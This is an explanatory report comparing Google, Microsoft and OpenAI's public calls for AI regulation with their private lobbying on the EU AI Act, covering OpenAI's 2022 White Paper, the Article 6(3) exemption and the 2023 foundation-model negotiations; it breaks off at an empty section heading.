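# AI companies' public commitments to responsible AI and their lobbying on the EU AI Act

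## What did AI companies promise in public, and what did the EU propose to require?

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. During the negotiations, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each said publicly that governments should regulate AI, but each also lobbied EU officials for changes that would have reduced its own duties. The contrast became widely known in June 2023, when Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME magazine that OpenAI had asked EU officials in 2022 to make the draft Act less strict. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just spent a month touring world capitals and calling for global AI regulation.

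A company can want one kind of regulation and oppose another without contradicting itself. Judging whether a company was inconsistent therefore has to start with what it said it wanted, and the companies' public statements differ considerably.

### What the companies said they supported

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018. It listed seven aims, among them avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and staying accountable to people. It also named four kinds of application it would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. These were promises about Google's own conduct, and the company did not ask for a law. No outsider could enforce the list of excluded applications, which Google dropped when it rewrote the principles in February 2025. Google also said that it would consider its own role when judging whether a technology might do harm, and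 it distinguished supplying general-purpose tools from building custom solutions. That distinction is relevant to the later fight in Brussels over the AI Act.

By January 2020 Google also wanted legislation. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2020), who also heads its parent company Alphabet, argued in *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, an article for the Financial Times, that AI was too important not to regulate. He asked for rules in proportion to the risk, with room for each sector to apply them differently. He thought existing law, such as the EU's data protection regulation or the rules on medical devices, was a good start for some uses, but that self-driving cars needed new law.

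He made the same case in a speech in Brussels, and the timing was probably deliberate. *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’* (Drozdiak, 2020) noted that the Commission was weeks away from presenting its plans, and that an early draft contained binding requirements for "high-risk sectors". *Google’s Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation* (Zakrzewski, 2020), in the Washington Post, remarked that technology executives were embracing regulation as long as they got it on their own terms. That is a guess about motive, but Pichai had not offered to accept whatever the EU decided. Google has kept to the middle ground since. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) describes Google's June 2026 paper on US policy as rejecting both overly restrictive rules and an unregulated "Wild West".

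Microsoft adopted six ethical principles in 2018 and later turned them into requirements for its own staff. The second version of its Responsible AI Standard, released in June 2022, breaks a broad principle such as accountability into impact assessments, data governance and human oversight, and sets steps that product teams must take for each (Microsoft, 2022). Under the Standard, Microsoft withdrew tools that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces and restricted access to facial recognition. But these were internal rules, and the company itself wrote that the law was "lagging behind".

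A year later, *Governing AI*, a blueprint of 25 May 2023 by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), proposed different legal rules for different layers of the technology. Smith argued that existing law would often be enough for applications. Laws against discrimination in mortgage lending, for example, still apply when a bank uses AI. He wanted a new government agency and a licensing requirement for a small class of "highly capable" models. Developers would have to notify the agency of large training runs, assess the models for dangerous capabilities and let outside experts test them before release. Operators of the datacentres that run such models would also need a licence.

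The idea of licences had come from Altman, who testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, he called regulation of AI essential and suggested that the US government "consider" licensing or registration for models above a certain threshold of capabilities. Companies would test those models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Asked where the threshold should lie, Altman said lawmakers could set it by computing power, but he preferred to set it by what a model can do, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The choice matters because computing power is easy to measure, while there was no agreed measure of dangerous capability. Smith proposed starting with computing power and replacing it soon.

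Altman's proposal was therefore strict, but only for the most powerful models, and he addressed it to Washington. The senators liked it, and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes that remark but argues that the licensing plan was not ready. According to Hendrix's (2023) *Transcript* of the hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery instead asked Congress to regulate specific uses of AI and not the technology itself. When Altman next testified in Congress, in May 2025, his emphasis had shifted, and Fortune (2025) reported him stressing that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down.

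The AI companies that called for regulation wanted at least two different kinds. Google and IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, mostly through each sector's regulators. OpenAI wanted licences for the most capable models, and Microsoft wanted both those licences and existing law for everything built on the models. None of the four had promised to support the AI Act as the Commission wrote it.

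### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) sorted AI systems by intended use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems could be sold only under strict conditions. This group covered safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems used in a list of sensitive areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. For a third group, people would have to be told when they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The proposal would place no new obligations on other systems.

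Nearly all the proposed requirements applied to high-risk systems. Their providers would have to manage risks, check the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. They would then have to certify that their systems complied, which they could do without an outside auditor for most of the listed areas.

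The scheme depended on a system's "intended purpose", the use for which its provider designed and sold it. That works for a tool built to analyse X-rays, but a general-purpose AI model has no single purpose. The same model can draft a birthday speech, summarise a contract or rank job applicants, and only ranking job applicants is on the high-risk list. The 2021 text had no category for such a model. Lawmakers could treat it as high-risk from the start because of how it might be used, or treat it as harmless until someone put it to a risky use.

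To see the difference, suppose a supermarket chain uses a general-purpose model to rank 5,000 applications for 200 jobs. Someone should check that the ranking does not penalize, for example, women who took years off to raise children.

If the law binds the provider, the model's developer must do this work before selling access. It must assess the risks of using the model in hiring, examine the training data for bias, document the results and make sure a recruiter can overrule the ranking. It must do the same for exam marking, credit scoring and every other listed use, even though most of its customers may only want the model for everyday tasks such as writing email. If the law binds the deployer, the supermarket must do the checking. It knows the jobs and the applicants, and it can have a recruiter reread the rejected applications. But it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model,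 and it may have no staff who know how to test for bias.

Under the 2021 text, the supermarket's duties depended on what it had bought. If a software firm had built a recruitment product on top of the model, that firm was the provider, and the supermarket (a "user" in the proposal, a "deployer" in the final Act) had the lighter duties of following the instructions, monitoring the system and keeping the logs. The developer of the underlying model had no duties, even though the software firm could hardly document the training data without the developer's help. If the supermarket used the model directly, it had arguably, and probably without realizing it, become the provider of a high-risk system.

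In its undated paper *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, Google argued that whoever deploys an AI application should carry out the risk assessment, since only the deployer knows the context. It also argued that the deployer alone should bear any duty of disclosure. Google compared the supplier of a general AI component to a brickmaker, who cannot foresee every building its bricks will be used for. The comparison is fair for a component's uses but weaker for its properties, because brickmakers in the EU have to declare the strength of their bricks, and a builder can test a brick far more easily than a deployer such as a supermarket can test a language model. Google did accept that suppliers can give general information about how their systems work and what their limits are.

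Microsoft's position was more mixed. Speaking in Brussels on 29 June 2023, Smith said that responsibility should lie with those closest to the decisions on design, deployment and use (*Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith, 2023). That would often mean the customer. But he wanted the most capable foundation models to carry obligations too, and he said he fully supported the Act's requirements to manage and test for risks in high-risk systems and to label AI-generated content.

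### How a proposal becomes law

The Commission's text was only a first draft. According to the briefing *Artificial intelligence act*, the law falls under the ordinary legislative procedure, which gives the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the ministers of the member states) equal power over the outcome. Each prepares its own version. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed talks, called a trilogue, to agree on a common text, and Parliament and Council vote on it.

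Lobbyists can try to influence an EU law at every stage. While the Commission is drafting, they answer consultations and meet officials. Large technology companies used this stage to argue that providers should assess their own high-risk systems, according to *The lobbying ghost in the machine* by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns for stricter limits on corporate lobbying. In Parliament, lobbyists can offer wording to members willing to propose amendments. In the Council, they can lobby national ministries. In October 2021, the country chairing the Council's meetings gave the others two weeks to comment on the first 29 articles of the Act. Eighteen countries replied, and the Council then had a redraft based partly on their comments. A company that had persuaded one ministry could hope that its argument would appear in that country's reply.

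The trilogue is the hardest stage for outsiders to follow because few people take part and drafts circulate privately, if at all. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that this favours lobbyists with money and good connections. That seems likely, since lobbyists have to know what is being negotiated before they can influence it.

### The expert group and the charge of ethics washing

The first dispute over industry's influence began before the AI Act had been drafted. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines. Companies including Google and IBM had seats. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the few ethicists in the group, was asked to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He worked on them with a machine-learning specialist from the online retailer Zalando. Their list included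 lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

The guidelines came out in April 2019 without any red lines. Metzinger wrote in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel that month that the group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, had asked him to take out the word "non-negotiable". By his account, industry representatives and other members who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing the term "red lines" altogether. Some of the items were dropped, and the rest stayed in as "critical concerns". Metzinger called the outcome ethics washing, by which he meant that industry cultivates a debate about ethics to buy time, distract the public, and prevent or delay binding rules. He also thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time.

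This account comes from one participant, Metzinger, who was on the losing side. The wording did change, but his explanation is open to argument, since some members may have thought that guidelines were the wrong place for bans. Two years later the Commission revived at least one of the red lines by proposing to ban social scoring by public authorities, but it left military AI outside the Act entirely. A defender of the group could call that the normal path from ethics to law, though Metzinger could reply that it delayed the ban by two years.

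Critics often conflate ethics washing with regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it regulates, but the two charges need different evidence. Ethics washing is meant to keep law away. Evidence of it would be principles that change nothing inside the company, or a company offering its principles as a substitute for rules. Google's 2018 principles are open to that suspicion. Altman's request for licences is not, because a licence is binding law, but it is open to the charge of capture. Captured rules can be lax, or strict in a way that suits established firms, which can pay for compliance when a start-up cannot. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the charge of capture in 2023 against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He said their warnings about AI, if they succeeded, would leave a small number of companies in control of it. Meta,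 which gave its own models away, also had an interest in the argument.

The companies say their principles are not meant to replace law. Pichai wrote in 2020 that principles that stay on paper are meaningless, and that government regulation also has an important role. Google's later recommendations describe self-regulation as vital but "not enough". Google's *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, from May 2023, describes the company's own practices, shared industry standards and government policy as all essential. Smith said in Brussels that guardrails should not be left to technology companies alone, and that Microsoft would test all its AI systems before release without waiting for the Act to apply.

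This argument has some merit. A firm that already carries out impact assessments and keeps records of its data will find the Act's high-risk duties much easier to meet, and Microsoft's Standard overlaps a good deal with the Commission's list. But because the companies have said their own safeguards are not enough, they are in a weak position to cite those safeguards to officials as a reason for lighter duties.

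## What did OpenAI, Google and Microsoft ask EU officials for in private?

In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials at the Commission and the Council a seven-page paper, the *OpenAI White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The company described its precautions at length, called them "industry-leading" and asked for four changes to the draft law. The paper was unpublished until TIME obtained it from the Commission under freedom of information rules and printed it in full with its report of 20 June 2023.

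Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels three months before the paper. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, they worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo anonymously that the employees described their efforts to reduce risks but never explicitly said that OpenAI should face lighter rules because of them. The source added, "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." The company apparently set out its view on that in the White Paper.

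### OpenAI's four requests

The first request concerned general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. In June 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, had proposed rules for them. A provider would be exempt if its instructions explicitly ruled out every high-risk use, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward providers for not studying misuse, since they would then have no such reasons. It proposed to exempt any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took "reasonable mitigation measures".

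The objection to the French wording is good, but OpenAI's replacement was generous to providers because it did not say who would judge whether the measures were reasonable. It is still unsettled how far a company can disclaim high-risk uses. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would in effect treat a broadly marketed multi-purpose system as having high-risk purposes unless its provider had clearly excluded them in all its documentation. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warned that a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

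OpenAI also wanted Parliament to drop an amendment from April 2022. The amendment would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", or some kinds of realistic audio and video. The members of Parliament behind it seem to have intended it to apply more narrowly. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence Tudorache Benifei report extends list of systems* describes the addition as covering systems that can write informative or scientific articles. But GPT-3 could produce human-sounding text of any kind, so OpenAI had reason to fear that the wording covered the whole model. It suggested relying on the Act's transparency rules instead, and strengthening them if necessary, so that providers would have to watermark their output or be able to confirm that their system had generated it. Parliament dropped the amendment,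 and the adopted Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, which is close to what OpenAI had suggested.

OpenAI's third request was to exempt safety updates from recertification. The provider of a high-risk system has to certify it again after a "substantial modification", and OpenAI feared that this would delay safety fixes, for example when new forms of hate speech appear. The exemption would not apply if the provider could reasonably expect the change to do harm. If harm came to light later, the provider would have to undo the change and certify the system before trying again. The adopted Act has no such exemption. It does spare providers a new certification for changes they planned for in the original one, which helps with foreseeable updates but not with sudden fixes.

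Finally, OpenAI wanted narrower entries for hiring and education on the high-risk list. It agreed that a system should be high-risk if it makes hiring decisions or is a primary input to them, and said it would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job. But the Commission's list also included systems for "advertising vacancies", which might cover a customer's product for writing job descriptions, and systems for assessing students, which might cover a tool that drafts exam questions for a teacher to edit. OpenAI proposed limiting both entries to uses with a "material impact" on someone's job or education.

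Under OpenAI's wording, the supermarket that ranks 5,000 applicants would still have been using a high-risk system, because the new entry listed screening and filtering applications. Other tools might not have counted as high-risk, because the entry applied to systems "intended to make decisions", and a provider could argue that software which only advises a recruiter makes no decisions. The entry in the adopted Act refers to "targeted job advertisements", so it probably doesn't cover a tool for writing job descriptions.

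Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, reviewed the White Paper for TIME and said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." Chander was referring to the amendment on human-sounding text, and the remark is accurate about that, but OpenAI did not get the exception for safety updates that it also requested in the White Paper. Chander also thought the company had used the public benefits of AI to mask a financial interest in weaker rules.

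TIME reported that several of OpenAI's proposals made it into the text that Parliament adopted as its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. The report calls this the "final text" of the law, but the trilogue negotiations were still to come, and the Act did not become law until 2024.

OpenAI told TIME it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, to explain how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft as it then stood. It said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI tools. A spokesperson also said the company had backed the late decision to treat foundation models as a separate category, with fewer duties than high-risk systems.

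OpenAI also demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission on 31 March 2023, and an employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", OpenAI's term for releasing a model and adjusting it as people use it. The company told officials it could instruct the model to refuse certain requests, such as explaining how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had already found prompts that bypassed such refusals. That weakens the White Paper's argument, which depends on the safeguards working.

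### The exemption for systems that assist human decisions

OpenAI's request on hiring and education touched on a much larger dispute over which systems should count as high-risk. Under the Commission's proposal, every system intended for a listed use was high-risk. By the summer of 2023, both the Council and Parliament wanted exceptions. The Council would have excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, as Access Now's *Joint statement* explains. Parliament would have counted a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that saw no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would have had three months to respond.

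Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, told TIME that an exemption added after September 2022 "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The exemption does resemble what OpenAI wanted, but at least one government was looking for ways to narrow the rules before OpenAI sent its White Paper. In July 2022, the Czech government had proposed letting the Commission remove uses from the list of high-risk uses, a proposal OpenAI welcomed in the paper.

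Civil society groups objected above all that the exemption would let providers decide for themselves whether the high-risk rules applied to their systems. The 2021 proposal already let most providers of high-risk systems certify their own compliance with those rules. In the joint statement, the groups warned that unscrupulous developers would use the exemption to avoid the Act's basic requirements, that responsible ones would be at a disadvantage, and that national authorities lacked the resources to check. AlgorithmWatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023) dates the statement to 7 September and puts the number of organisations supporting it at 118.

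The signatories blamed lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" but cited no documents as evidence. On hiring and education, at least, OpenAI had asked lawmakers to rewrite the list, not to let each provider judge its own case. Parliament could have excluded exam questions and job descriptions by name without giving providers any discretion.

The negotiators kept the exemption but tightened it. Before the October talks, the Council of the European Union considered a compromise in which listed systems would be high-risk by default and be exempted only "exceptionally". Parliament's Legal Service then criticised the exemptions. Parliament told Alexander Schmalenberger, who had requested a copy of the service's paper, that it was only an informal "non-paper", dated 13 October, though press reports had called it a legal opinion (Schmalenberger, *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion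 on high-risk classification ‘filters’*, 2023). Leading members of Parliament largely kept the exemptions anyway, according to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported that the negotiators had agreed on the wording by 26 October.

The result is Article 6(3) of the Act, which Parliament passed on 13 March 2024. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, it must do at least one of four things:

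- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a human assessment;
- prepare material for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Otherwise, the provider judges whether its system is high-risk, but it must document its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show its reasoning to the authorities if they ask. Parliament had wanted providers to notify the authorities and wait, but they no longer have to.

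The supermarket's software profiles applicants by scoring their likely performance, so its provider cannot use the exemption, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. A tool that polishes a job description written by a person would be exempt if it were on the list at all. OpenAI had drawn roughly the same distinction, but it had asked about only two areas on the list, while the exemption applies to all of them. The legal scholars Friedl and Gil Gasiola, in *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, thought that late decisions in the negotiations had wasted some of the Act's power to protect people. How much the exemption weakens protection depends mainly on whether authorities check the register, since providers have an interest in finding their own systems harmless.

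### Google, Microsoft and the duties of deployers

OpenAI's lobbying followed that of larger companies. Corporate Europe Observatory published its study of the lobbying in February 2023, four months before TIME's report. The study used documents from freedom of information requests and interviews with about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts. Its main finding was that Google and Microsoft wanted the duties for high-risk uses to fall on the companies that used a general-purpose system in those ways, not on the company that built it.

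In a paper dated 11 July 2022, Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their providers would find the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Google also complained that the French draft "completely shifts the burden" to providers. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, arguing that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. It said a provider could not comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing what a customer would use a tool for.

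The US government took the same side in a paper on the Czech draft, warning that providers "may have limited visibility" of how customers later use their systems (quoted in Open Future, *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers*, 2022).

As the supermarket's case illustrates, this argument is convincing for human oversight but weak for training data, which only the developer can check. The French draft had also set lighter requirements for general-purpose providers than for high-risk ones, and would have let the general-purpose providers check their own compliance. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) went further than the French in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, arguing that the Act's whole approach of sorting systems by risk was too limited for a system like ChatGPT.

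Some of this lobbying was public. Microsoft's letter was an open letter, and Marian Croak, a Google vice president, had made the company's case at a public conference in April 2022. The phrase "covert defanging" in the study's subtitle better fits the work of trade associations. In September 2022 BSA, a software industry group that Microsoft founded in 1988, organized a letter urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI on the grounds that they would burden developers "large and small". Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads an association of small European technology firms, said that Big Tech had asked some of its members to sign. The association advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that exempting the large providers would leave smaller firms to do the compliance work.

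Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, did sign. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that it forms its positions with its member associations, and that the duties would have applied to many European start-ups too. Small firms could have had interests on either side, depending on whether they built general-purpose systems or bought them.

In private meetings, Google, Microsoft and Meta also cited their corporate principles as evidence that they could reliably assess their own high-risk systems. This is the closest example in the documents to ethics washing as Metzinger described it, although the companies were asking to check their own compliance with a law, not to be exempt from one. Google and Meta did not respond to Corporate Europe Observatory's questions, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" the request for comment.

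Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the lobbying appeared to have worked, because in December 2022 the Council put off deciding which rules general-purpose AI should follow. But the minutes it obtained also show that several governments had wanted to leave such systems out, but not why. The group thought strict duties for general-purpose AI were "highly unlikely" to emerge from the final negotiations, but the adopted Act has a separate chapter on these models.

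### Did technology companies want weaker rules than other businesses?

Released documents show what a few large companies asked for, but not whether those companies were unusual. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses from organisations in the EU to the Commission's 2020 public consultation, held a year before it proposed the Act. About 40 per cent came from companies and business associations.

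In the questionnaire, respondents rated how important it was for the law to include each of six kinds of mandatory requirement, including human oversight, good training data and clear liability rules, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged each respondent's ratings.

| Respondents | Average support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|
| Businesses | 4.18 |
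| Academic institutions | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted laxer rules than every other group, and the gap was statistically significant. They also worried less about the dangers of AI. Their average rating was still somewhat closer to "very important" than to the middle of the scale, which suggests that most businesses that answered were not asking the EU to leave AI unregulated.

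Technology firms scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology firms may have wanted predictable rules. But with only 52 technology respondents, the study could have missed a modest difference. An average over 52 organisations is also weak evidence about Google or Microsoft in particular.

The consultation also did not cover who should have to meet the requirements, which was the question that mattered most in 2022. A company could call human oversight "very important" and still insist that its customers provide it. The responses therefore fit well with what Google and Microsoft later said in private, when they accepted strict requirements in general but objected to having to meet them for general-purpose systems.

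### Was OpenAI hypocritical?

OpenAI faces most of the accusations of hypocrisy because it had asked for regulation more prominently than any other company. On 24 May 2023, eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act. He objected mainly to the high-risk category, which might cover ChatGPT and GPT-4. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He also said that there were "technical limits to what's possible", but that the law was "not inherently flawed".

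The same day, Altman told Reuters that the current draft "would be overregulating" but that he had heard it was "going to get pulled back". Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, replied that the rules protected citizens and "cannot be bargained". Two days after the remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023).

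The White Paper came eight months before the testimony and predated the release of ChatGPT, so OpenAI may have changed its mind as its technology improved. But that does not excuse the London remark, which came a week after the testimony and concerned OpenAI's newest products.

A better defence is that the two positions are compatible. Altman wanted licences for models above some threshold of capability. The high-risk label would have applied to a general-purpose system, however weak, because someone might use it in hiring or education. It is reasonable to think that a future model able to help build weapons should need a licence, and that GPT-3 should not have to meet the rules for recruitment software. OpenAI did not hide this view, since Altman told reporters in London much the same thing the company had written to officials. The White Paper also stated that AI needs oversight "beyond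 industry alone".

Leufer told TIME that OpenAI tells politicians to regulate it and boasts about its safety work, but says no when they propose to "set that as a regulatory floor". This criticism is harder to answer, though not entirely fair. OpenAI did offer to make misuse assessments and mitigation a legal condition for avoiding the high-risk label, and it suggested a duty to watermark AI-generated content. But it did not propose that the law require companies to review who signs up for their models, monitor and audit customers' applications, or give extra scrutiny to uses in fields such as medicine and finance, all of which it told officials it did itself.

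The charge of hypocrisy is therefore too strong, but OpenAI gave up little by supporting regulation. The licences Altman asked for had no agreed threshold, and there was no bill to introduce them. The rules he objected to were in a draft law that might soon have applied to ChatGPT.

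## How was the 2023 fight over foundation models fought and settled?

In December 2022, the Council of the European Union put off the question of general-purpose AI. Its new Article 4b left the Commission to decide which of the high-risk requirements would apply, and how, and covered only general-purpose systems that might be used in a high-risk area. Parliament was still writing its own version of the Act and had to decide what to do about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few days before the Council's decision.

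In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying as high-risk AI systems that write complex texts without human oversight. That would have covered ChatGPT whatever people used it for. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

Members of Parliament registered 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month that year, according to *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 study of the lobbying by Corporate Europe Observatory. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told the Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT to her, assured her it was doing all it could for safety and asked for "flexibility". Members of Microsoft's ethics team argued for voluntary commitments. Microsoft told the Commission in March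 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". In May, Smith proposed licences that would regulate the technology itself.

Parliament gave up the March plan, and the text it adopted on 14 June created a separate category for foundation models, meaning models "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many tasks, as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) explains. A new Article 28b would have required their providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. LexBlog lists further duties to examine training data for bias, reach "appropriate levels" of performance and cybersecurity, meet sustainability standards and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative models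 such as ChatGPT would also have had to disclose that content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Corporate Europe Observatory credits the lobbying with Parliament's retreat from the high-risk label. That may be right, but Voss's objection was a good one regardless of who else made it, and Article 28b still applied to every foundation model whatever its use, which neither the Commission's text nor the Council's had done. Chander of European Digital Rights thought the article too limited, but Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* called it too broad and vague for anyone to comply with, since it used the word "appropriate" six times. Researchers at Stanford University found that developers' practices at the time largely fell short of its requirements, especially on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use,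 so the companies had a practical reason to fight it.

### What the meetings and the money show

Corporate Europe Observatory measured companies' access to Parliament using a list of registered meetings that the parliamentary monitoring site Parltrack had collected on 12 October 2023. It counted a meeting as one on AI if the title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, and it classified the visitors using public information. Of 277 meetings on AI in 2023, 185 (67 per cent) were with companies or trade associations, up from 56 per cent in 2019–2022. About one in ten were with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 (87 per cent) were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners or their staff.

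The imbalance is too large to be an artifact of the method, but the exact numbers are imprecise because they depend on what members chose to register and how they described it. A keyword search misses a meeting about Article 28b that was registered as "digital policy", and it includes one about AI in farming. "Industry" also includes European firms that only buy AI models, whose interests may have differed from the developers'. The group's later report gives 78 per cent for the Commission's meetings in 2023, perhaps because it covers the whole year.

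Access to lawmakers does not necessarily mean influence over them. Members of Parliament held 225 of the 277 meetings before the June vote, then voted for duties that the companies spent the rest of the year trying to weaken.

Spending is an even rougher measure, because the totals don't show how much went on the AI Act. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that the digital industry declared €97 million of EU lobbying in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, a rise of 56 per cent in four years. The latest total covers 733 companies and associations (TechCentral.ie, *Wave of lobbying threatens years of progress in pro-consumer regulation*, 2025), which also lobby on competition, online platforms and much else. Meta spent €10 million and Microsoft €7 million (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high,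 report claims*, 2025).

### What the companies sent to governments

The papers the companies sent to national governments during the trilogue are better evidence of what they wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained them from the Swedish government under freedom of information rules. In early September 2023 Google wrote that the Act should cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". The Act would then have imposed no duties for a model as powerful as GPT-4 unless someone deployed it for a use on the high-risk list.

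Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's because it thought the Council's would class many low-risk systems as high-risk. But it wanted to exempt models that a company had not put on the market, and to remove the references to independent experts from the rules for foundation models. The request to remove the experts is hard to reconcile with Smith's call in May for outside experts to test the most capable models. Article 28b also covered weaker models, which may explain the request, but Microsoft could have asked to keep the experts for the strongest models.

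The US government made a milder request on the same point. In August 2023 it sent European officials suggested edits, one of which would have required the experts to be only "sufficiently" independent.

Meta went into the most detail. Trilogue negotiators work from a four-column table, with three columns for the Commission, Parliament and Council texts and one for the agreed wording. Meta sent governments its own 134-page version, with "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth column and reasons for rewriting dozens of articles. Meta did not hide its authorship, and officials may well find such a document useful. But Corporate Europe Observatory is right that rights groups could hardly afford to match it.

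All three companies opposed the copyright summary. Microsoft called it "disproportionate and burdensome", Google thought it unnecessary, and Meta argued that the AI Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. Bitkom (2023), a German digital industry association, also wanted copyright kept out of the Act. The three companies also objected to reporting the environmental impact of their models, though Microsoft would have accepted a focus on energy efficiency. Microsoft wanted the duty to disclose AI to apply only to images, audio and video, and Google wanted it to apply only to deepfakes; either change would have excluded text written by chatbots.

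### The October compromise and the November revolt

Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, proposed a compromise for the trilogue of 24 October. According to Hub France IA (2024), all foundation models would have to meet transparency requirements. "Very capable" models, identified by the computing power used to train them, would have to meet additional ones, and so would general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users. Negotiators were considering regular checks by outside auditors for the very capable models. The Future Society, an AI policy group, estimated that about ten providers would be in this category, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

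Google (2023) asked negotiators to reject the category for widely used systems and called computing power an unsuitable criterion. It wanted a code of practice, drawn up with industry, for the most advanced models.

In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the Spanish plan, Microsoft argued for rules "focusing only on the most capable category of models". Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. That is quite possible, but the wording is weak evidence, because Smith had publicly proposed special rules for the most capable models in May.

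The talks broke down on 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper made public by Euractiv (*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023), they proposed codes of conduct instead. Developers would publish data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, and would face no sanctions at first (Agence Europe, *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*). The law would regulate general-purpose systems and their uses, but not the underlying models.

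Under "mandatory self-regulation", companies could choose whether to sign up, but the rules would bind those that did, according to The Decoder. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory with no way to enforce it, and argued that the plan would shift compliance costs to the thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that use the models. The German AI Association (2023) backed the three governments because it found tiered rules impractical and inflexible.

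### Were the three governments acting for American companies?

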